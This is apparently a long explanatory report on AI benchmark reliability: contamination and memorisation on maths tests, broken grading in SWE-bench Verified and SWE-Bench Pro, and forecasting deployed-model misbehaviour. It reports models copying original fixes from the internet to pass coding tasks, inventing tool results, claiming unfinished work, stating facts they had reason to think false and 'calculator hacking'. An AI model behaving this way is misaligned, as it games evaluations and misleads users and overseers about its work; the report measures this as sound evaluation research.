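| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | −1.4 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 ± 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 ± 2.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 ± 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | +3.8 ± 3.0 |

Microsoft's Phi models and those from the French company Mistral scored lower on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. The paper labels its p-values as two-tailed, but they are one-tailed, which makes the drops look more significant than they would on a two-tailed test. On a two-tailed test at the 5% level, 17 of the 63 models scored significantly lower and two scored significantly higher. Chance alone would produce about three significant changes in total.

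A drop in score did not mean that a model had only memorised answers. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, roughly as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

### Why the strongest models did not drop

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' steady scores. The developers may have kept test problems out of the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. The team prefers the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

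Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items and would solve a share a of items it has not seen. If the memorised items are of typical difficulty, the score is too high by

error from memorised items = m × (1 − a)

since memorisation helps only on items the model would otherwise get wrong. The bookkeeping firm's model had memorised 20% of the questions and could solve 75% of unseen ones, which gives the 5-point error. A model that can solve 93% of unseen problems would gain only 1.4 points from memorising 20% of a test. That is less than the 2 points by which GPT-4o's interval extends on each side.

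A rebuilt test thus measures how far memorisation has distorted a score, but it gives little evidence about whether the original test has leaked. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know how well GPT-4o does school arithmetic, because its score is about right whether or not the test leaked. But the same training data could cause a large error on a harder test, where a is lower.

### Looking for memorised text

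Rebuilding a test takes a lot of work, so researchers have also looked for easier ways to detect contamination. Developers often search their training data for long sequences of words that also appear in a benchmark, and delete the matches. This requires access to the data, which outsiders rarely have. The search can also miss paraphrased questions, fragments of solutions and synthetic text based on the originals, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

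Another method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. A model tends to give a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Zhang and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per character for the GSM8k test problems:

average log-probability = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters, and each xᵢ is a token (a word or part of a word). Models with higher values tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's abstract gives this figure as r², but the analysis gives it as the correlation, whose square is only 0.13. So the probabilities only weakly predict the size of the drop.

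For some models, the log-probability they gave the test was a poor guide to how far their scores dropped. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest log-probability of all and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their drops were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd had a rather low value and one of the largest drops. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores passed on information about the correct reasoning. Developers can also raise a benchmark score without showing the model the test's text, by training on very similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best. The Llemma models, by contrast, gave the test a high probability and had a few GSM8k problems in their published training data, but their scores hardly dropped.

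A more direct method is to give a model the beginning of a problem and check whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

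Nobody can reliably guess the second half of a word problem, so a result this high is strong evidence that the problems were in the training data. Newer tests support this. Both models reproduced 0% of the endings on the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5. On the AIME mathematics exam, the Qwen model completed 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

The completion test does not show how many points the leak added to Qwen's MATH-500 score. By the formula above, that depends on how many of the memorised problems the model could have solved anyway, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 also does well on some newer tests. A low completion rate is weaker evidence against a leak than a high rate is for one, because a model could have memorised the answer to a problem it cannot recite, or have seen the problem only in a translation or paraphrase.

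### When contamination changes a comparison

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for correct answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Several research groups had reported that this training improved Qwen models' performance on MATH-500 even when the program gave rewards at random. The same training did little for Llama. One possible explanation was that Qwen had strong mathematical skills that almost any training would bring out. Wu and colleagues suspected instead that Qwen had memorised the answers.

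To separate the two, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, so no model could have seen the problems before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps, using 700 problems for training and 300 for checking. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

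Qwen's base model scored much worse on questions in the official chat format, so part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from learning to handle that format. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to the way the training algorithm limits changes in token probabilities. In their example, a token's probability can move by up to 20% of its old value before the limit takes effect. A token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach. Only the lower limit can take effect, so random rewards push the probability up on average. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, and the pushes roughly cancel. Memorised answers consist largely of high-probability tokens, so even random rewards make the model more likely to produce them.

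Subtracting two scores on the same benchmark does not remove the error in this case. The leaked test affected the model's scores both before and after training, but training made the memorised answers easier to retrieve, so the error grew along with the score. A paired comparison would have given a narrow interval around a gain that came largely from memorisation.

However, the new problems are an imperfect control, because evaluating long arithmetic expressions is a different task from solving competition problems written in words. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for close answers, since the model almost never produced all the decimals. Random rewards might therefore fail on arithmetic for reasons unrelated to leaked questions. Contamination is the best explanation for the completion rates and the results on new problems taken together, but the training experiment alone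 would not establish it.

### An audit that deletes and rewrites questions

Song and colleagues tried to detect contamination without writing new questions. In their baseline, one copy of a model relays a multiple-choice question as fully as it can, and a second copy answers from that version alone. In the test condition, one to nine copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy sees only their combined output. These changes should make the questions harder, so Song and colleagues reason that if a model does better than in the baseline, cues in the altered questions are probably triggering its memory of the benchmark.

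They tested 12 models on 100 questions. With eight rewriting copies, 10 of the 12 models beat their own baseline. With nine copies, the models corrected 180 wrong baseline answers and made 116 correct ones wrong.

This is weak evidence of contamination, because the conditions differ in more than the damage to the question. The baseline has one intermediary and the test condition has up to nine. If each deletes a different part, the combined text may contain the whole question several times in different words, which could help a model that has never seen it. A fairer baseline would use the same number of intermediaries without any deletions. The study's only equal comparison is between one intermediary that rewrites the question and one that copies it faithfully. In that comparison, rewriting changed 112 answers from wrong to right and 150 from right to wrong, a net loss that one would expect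 on an uncontaminated test.

Some of the scores also suggest faults in the software. Qwen3.5-122B scored 39% in the baseline, 0% with three to seven rewriting copies, and 54% with eight. A model that guessed at random would get some multiple-choice questions right, so the program probably failed to pass on or read the answers in the runs that scored 0%. With only 100 questions, many of the smaller gains are within sampling error. Qwen3-Next-80B was the only model that beat its baseline in all nine settings, but its largest gain was 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 points on each side.

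### Private and refreshed tests

Keeping a test private should stop models from memorising it, but may not keep the test useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks for saturation, which occurs when the best models score so similarly that the test can no longer separate them. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and concluded that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone.

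The finding is less informative because the study included only four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones. If two of those four were saturated, a Wilson interval for the share of saturated private tests would run from 15% to 85%. The study also used one set of leaderboard results per benchmark, so it did not measure how quickly either kind of test became saturated.

Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. Akhtar and colleagues calculate an index from the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅:

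saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 when the scores are bunched together. Five models will produce a high index whether they have mastered the task or memorised the answers, so a private test that reaches saturation may have worked as intended.

The standard error in this index is also much larger than the usual one, because Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a benchmark of 10,000 items where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the usual standard error of the difference is 0.44 points, so the models are clearly distinguishable and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the benchmark counts as 100 items, the standard error rises to 4.4 points and the index to 0.82, which is high saturation in the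 study's classification. Using the full number of items ranks the benchmarks similarly but leaves only 18.3% of them in the same category. The count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 therefore depends heavily on this choice.

Keeping a test private has practical limits too. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept back a few extra ones to check for a leak later. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, and any model trained after publication could have seen it. Developers can also train on problems of the same type, even if the test itself stays secret.

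Another option is to replace the questions regularly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which takes its questions from recent sources. But every new batch is a replication and can be harder or easier than the last without its makers noticing, as happened with ImageNet. One check is to run a model whose training ended before either batch appeared. If its score also falls on the new batch, the new questions are probably harder. The model must be able to solve a fair share of both batches, which GPT-2 could not.

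## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

School arithmetic problems have one right answer, so the rebuilt version of GSM8k could be used to study memorisation with little concern about marking errors. Marking is harder for software bugs, because a bug can have many correct fixes and the tests have to accept all of them. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support from two widely used coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, within five months. The tests in both often marked correct work as wrong, and models had also memorised some of the answers in the first. Marking errors lower scores and memorisation raises them, so each can hide the effect of the other.

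### From a bug report to a mark

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each item is based on an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch, or set of changes to the code.

The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and is run again to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

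The tests come from the pull request, the package of changes in which a developer originally fixed the issue. It also supplies the reference fix. That developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to make them suit every other. Some are therefore too strict and reject correct patches, while others are too weak and accept wrong ones. If a is the share of tasks the model really solves, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and w the share of wrong patches that they accept, then

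score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

When r and w are both 10%, the tests lower the score of a model that really solves 90% of the tasks to 82% and raise the score of one that solves 20% to 26%.

### The audit of Verified

OpenAI already knew in August 2024 that some SWE-bench tests were too strict. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, published that month, describes an item whose test required the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had settled in a discussion the model could not see. To remove such items, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench items. It then worked with the benchmark's creators to release the 500 that had no major problems as SWE-bench Verified.

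Developers adopted Verified as a standard measure of coding ability, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 3.4 points on each side. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had selected the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers had reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

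- 35.5% had narrow tests, which enforce details of the original fix that a correct patch need not share.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for features that the issue never mentions.
- 5.1% had other faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the effect of a narrow test. The task is to make the project's diagrams show the type hints that programmers attach to variables. The original developer did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue does not mention that name. A patch that displays every type hint correctly fails with an import error if its function has a different name.

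The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two, which the issue didn't mention.

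59.4% of 138 tasks is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. That is within the interval around the leading model's 80.9%, so Verified could no longer distinguish that model from a perfect one.

### Signs of memorisation

Some models solved tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, which account for 6.2 points of its score, nearly twice the confidence interval's margin of about 3.5 points on each side. The tests for one task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

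OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or issue texts for some tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment from the old code word for word. These reproductions, like Qwen2.5's exact completions of MATH-500 problems, are strong evidence that the text was in the training data. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unknown how many of the 500 tasks each model has memorized.

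The evidence also doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) write in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a model can satisfy a requirement the issue omits by recalling the detail, guessing it, or inferring it from the surrounding code. A programmer who follows a project's naming habits will sometimes choose the same name as the original developer. The Django case is also ambiguous, since an experienced Django developer might know the release notes too.

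Press (2026), who co-wrote SWE-bench, rejects the claim that models score well because they trained on the answers. Early models scored close to 0% although the fixes were already public, so exposure alone cannot produce a high score. This is a good argument against attributing the whole rise to 80.9% to memorization, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Later models may remember more of their training data than early ones did, and a model that can already write most of a fix may need to recall only a function's name to complete it.

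### When memory hides a strict test

Subtracting 6.2 points from GPT-5.2's score would be the wrong correction. If the model was able to fix a bug but passed the narrow test only because it had memorized the expected name, the pass should count, because the test would have wrongly rejected a working fix that used a different name.

Suppose 80 of 500 tasks require a name that the issue leaves out. Model A can fix every bug but has memorised nothing and guesses none of the names, so it passes the other 420 tasks and scores 84%. Model B can fix only 90% of the bugs but has memorised the original fixes for 60 of the 80 faulty tasks. It passes those 60 and 378 of the other 420, and scores 87.6%.

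The weaker model scores 3.6 points higher than Model A. Its score is also more accurate, because its interval (84.7% to 90.5%) contains its true figure of 90%, while Model A's interval (80.8% to 87.2%) misses its true figure of 100%. Removing the leaked tasks would not correct this error unless someone also repaired the tests.

### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers instead report SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) had tried to prevent both faults. They took the public tasks only from projects with copyleft licences, whose terms create legal risks for companies that train on the code, and bought private code from start-ups for a separate set of tasks. To deal with strict tests, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and the names of any new functions that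 the tests would call. Under this rule, the description of the pylint task would have included the function name `get_annotation`.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with the additions and 8.4% without them, on the same tests. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid solutions when the model is not told what the tests require. Part of the gap may also exist because a list of requirements makes the programming easier.

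The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks. Scale AI's leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports a 95% confidence interval for each score, calculated with the usual formula. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the higher score to Claude Fable 5, and that score has an interval of ±2.9 points.

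The starting figure makes the rise look larger than it was. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at its medium reasoning setting, with limits of 50 turns and $2. At its high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits, 36.3% on the leaderboard (250 turns and no spending limit), and 41.8% in the main results from Deng and colleagues. The rise is 57 points from 23.3%, but 44 points from 36.3% and 39 points from 41.8%. None of the intervals on these scores, of 3 to 4 points on each side, accounts for the choice of turn and spending limits.

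### The retraction

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI retracted its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, based on their instructions, their tests and several models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

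The faults included strict tests and missing requirements, as in Verified, along with weak tests and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

These counts are hard to reconcile with a score of 80.3%. Even a model that passed every sound task would need some broken ones to get that far:

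least share of the score from broken tasks = score + share of broken tasks − 100%

At least 7.7 points of the score therefore came from broken tasks by the first review's count, and at least 14.4 points by the second's. These minimums are about three to five times the interval's margin of error of 2.9 points. The actual figures are higher if the model failed any sound tasks.

Weak tests could account for some of these passes, because they are easy to satisfy. In the two reviews, weak tests were the main fault in 4.1% and 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those tasks lowers the minimum to 3.6 or 5.0 points, all from tasks with misleading instructions or with tests for something the instructions omit. A model may still pass such a task if it happens to write the version that the test accepts or has memorized the original fix.

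Some models solved tasks by looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports that one leading model had copied the original fixes from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. With access to the source blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 tasks, or 15.6 points. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for a similar reason, according to The Decoder.

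### How far to trust OpenAI's audits

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. Faulty tasks are concentrated in that group because, as models improve, they solve the sound tasks but still fail the impossible ones. Tasks proven faulty make up 16.4% of Verified as a whole, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Some of those may have weak tests, which an audit of failures is likely to miss because a wrong patch that passes is counted as a success.

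For Pro, people reviewed only the tasks that the filter flagged, so the counts omit any faults the filter missed. The reviewers might also have been too strict. OpenAI does not mention including sound tasks among the flagged ones, and without them there is no way to measure how often reviewers call a good task broken.

OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models these benchmarks rank. It retracted its support for Pro about a month after Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had helped create Verified and had publicly recommended Pro, so both audits were embarrassing for it. The audits are better judged by whether people without OpenAI's stake in the rankings find the same faults.

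Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, checked every task in both benchmarks for overly strict tests. They gave the instructions and tests for each task to two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and flagged a task only if both models judged its tests too strict. On 206 tasks whose status was known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in Pro (35%). The error rate for Pro is less certain, because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound.

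They also tested these verdicts by running code. A language model loosened the strict tests in Verified, and the researchers used the new versions to re-grade 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% passed. Loosening a good test also lets more patches through, so for comparison they did the same to tasks that neither judge had criticised, and 29% passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected patches were correct. Counting every newly accepted patch as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points, to the score of each of the 30 best systems. That is an upper limit, because some of these patches may have errors that the loosened tests no longer check for.

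Another estimate comes from Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve took 30 random tasks from Pro and had a language model judge the patches of ten systems. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. With these rates, the formula above would give a model that solved every task a score of 76%, which is lower than Claude Fable 5's actual score. Either the rates are too high or strict tests lower some models' scores less than others', as they would if a model had learned what the tests expected. With only 30 tasks, the 24% could easily be off by 15 points, so the contradiction is weak evidence for either explanation.

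### Wrong patches that pass

Aggarwal and Hu looked only at patches that had failed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches among those that had passed. They had a language model write extra tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. The model also wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote more tests to catch them.

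The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best systems on Verified. The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the leading system dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 systems changed rank. Because the error differed between systems, subtracting one system's score from another's would not have removed it.

Stricter tests can have the same fault that OpenAI found. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. The average drop is 11.2 points if the 53 tasks are excluded. One of their examples is still debatable. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and 25 patches fail the new test because they don't work when the password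 is a number instead of text. The original fix handles that case, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention it.

The number of wrong patches found depends heavily on the tests used. The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to Verified and found that 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. But when Yu and colleagues ran the same added tests on their own 11,041 patches, only 105 (about 1%) failed. A low count of wrong patches may mean only that nobody has written the tests that would catch them. Even a patch that fixes the bug may be unfit for use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass.

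The two corrections to Verified do not overlap, because one applies to patches that passed and the other to patches that failed. If the stronger tests are right and overly strict tests rejected none of its correct patches, the system that scored 78.8% actually solved 62% of the tasks. If all its passing patches were correct and it lost the full 12 points to overly strict tests, it solved about 91%. The confidence interval for its published score runs only from 75.2% to 82.4%.

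### The repaired version of Pro

In October 2026, staff at Scale AI and Reflection AI responded to the criticism of Pro by reviewing all 731 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that AI auditors had raised. Whenever an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. The table lists each task under its main fault.

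| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Fault in the grading software or its setup | 228 | 19 | Too low |
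| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

The 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of these changes concern the grading software, and many of those only narrowed the set of tests it runs. The omissions, contradictions and weak tests are closer to what OpenAI counted, and together they affect 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to the 27.4% in OpenAI's first review. The benchmark's makers had an incentive to find fewer faults than a critic would, so this agreement supports OpenAI's estimate better than a third OpenAI review would have. The engineers also rejected the auditors' complaints about 45 of 200 tasks, which is a reason not to rely on automatic audits alone.

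Scores on the repaired version are much higher. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, with an interval from 98.4% to 99.8%, and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. Part of the rise comes from removing strict tests. In a set of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, every system had failed the same 18 before the correction, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

The repairs may have raised the scores too far. One of the two AI audits looked for faults in tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed, so it would find many of the tests that wrongly reject those models' patches but few that wrongly accept them. Dan and colleagues list weak tests as the main fault in only 34 of the 731 tasks. When Yu and colleagues had earlier tried their stronger tests on 150 tasks from the original Pro, the average score fell by 16.5 points. They chose only tasks that at least one system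 had passed, so the drop across all of Pro would be smaller, but the result still suggests that more than 34 tasks had weak tests.

The new version also blocks models from looking up the original fixes during the test, but it doesn't prevent them from reproducing fixes memorized in training. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before any model on the new leaderboard was trained.

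## Predicting a model's behaviour on real user traffic

Even if the test questions haven't leaked and the answers are marked correctly, a score can mislead when users' requests differ from the test questions. The danger is greatest for rare failures, because a model may complete the whole test without producing one.

### A test with no failures

Suppose the bookkeeping firm worries that its model might tell a customer to skip a tax return that the law requires. Its staff draw 3,000 recent customer messages at random, and none of the model's replies makes this mistake. The usual formula fails at 0%, but the rule of three gives an upper limit for the failure rate after n trials with no failures:

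95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If 3,000 messages produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 0.1%.

Drug companies use the same rule when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For these trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An AI evaluator also has to ask whether the test inputs resemble those the model will receive.

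Suppose the firm's model makes the mistake in 2% of messages about foreign sales and in no others. At the time of the test, 0.1% of messages are about foreign sales, so the sample contains about three of them. The overall failure rate is 0.002%, so the test has a 94% chance of showing no failures, and the limit of 0.1% is correct. Then a group of online sellers signs up, and messages about foreign sales grow to 5% of the total. The failure rate rises fiftyfold to 0.1%, although the model hasn't changed.

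The new rate equals the limit from 3,000 messages only by coincidence, and a larger test could have misled the firm. A test of 30,000 messages would still have had a 55% chance of showing no failures, and the limit would then have been 0.01%, a tenth of the later rate. The firm would have learned more by calculating a limit for each kind of message. The shortcut 3/n is too rough for samples below about 30, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 63% for three messages without a failure, so the firm knew almost nothing about how its model handled foreign sales.

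### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer cannot sample a new model's production traffic (the requests that real users send to a deployed model) before releasing it. The closest substitute is the traffic of the model it will replace. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well that substitute works for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Their method has five steps:

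1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grader for each tracked behaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

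The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The same language models graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the study tests how well a simulation predicts the graders' counts, not whether those counts are right.

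The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these second forecasts. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

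### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

Williams and colleagues compared the simulations with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covers nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, which gives 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the right direction for 12 of those 13 changes, and Challenging Prompts for seven. Across all 27, the simulations were right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

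The simulations' lead of 12 correct predictions to seven is less secure than it looks. The two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremist content. Challenging Prompts had recorded no extremism failures for any of the models, so it couldn't predict a direction in those three cases. The simulations could, but their rates for the old and new models differed by only about one flagged reply in 200,000 each time. In the other ten cases, the simulations were right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times.

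Still, the result shows a weakness of difficult prompts. They can reveal whether a model fails under pressure, but they are deliberately unrepresentative of what users ask, so a model can improve on them while misbehaving more often in ordinary conversations.

### Predicting the rate itself

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and any method that ranks them roughly correctly will get a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a log-scale correlation of 0.88 between its forecasts and the outcomes, and 0.87 when the old model's rates are used as the forecasts, without any simulation.

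The registered test made this comparison more formally. With p for the forecast rate, N for the number of real replies and K for the number flagged, each forecast received the score

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulations had a lower loss than the old model's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average loss was slightly higher. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no evidence that simulating was better than assuming nothing would change.

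This result depended largely on a few common behaviours. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000. The sampling intervals assume about 200,000 simulated replies, the approximate number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study.

| Behaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | 95% sampling interval | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 179 to 218 | 206.8 |
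| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 16 to 30 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 11 to 22 | 15.9 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 313 to 365 | 246.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 19 to 33 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 6.5 to 16 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 112 to 144 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 to 4.4 | 35.2 |

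The first row shows the method's best result. False claims about tools tripled with the new model, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But its forecast for false statements of fact was less than half the actual rate, while the old model's rate would have been a fairly good guess.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulations predicted the changes that mattered better than the old rates did, with a smaller error for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. However, this comparison favours the simulations because it includes only behaviours for which the old rate turned out to be a poor forecast, and nobody knows which behaviours those will be before a release.

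The comparison with Challenging Prompts also depends on the version of the analysis. When the team converted the Challenging Prompts results into predicted rates, the simulations outperformed them with a p-value of 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April forecasts and 0.047 after corrections. The team had found an error in its Challenging Prompts calculations after seeing the outcomes, and fixing it made that method look better. The team therefore does not count the final p-value as confirmation.

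### A forecast that was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.4 would almost stop doing this, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies compared with 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but its actual rate was 35.2.

Sampling error cannot explain the difference. To avoid forecasts of exactly zero, the team calculated each one as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K and N now refer to the simulated replies. With about 200,000 simulated replies, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 means the grader flagged about three. An exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The actual rate was eight times the upper end. If the simulation had matched real traffic, the grader would have flagged about 70 replies.

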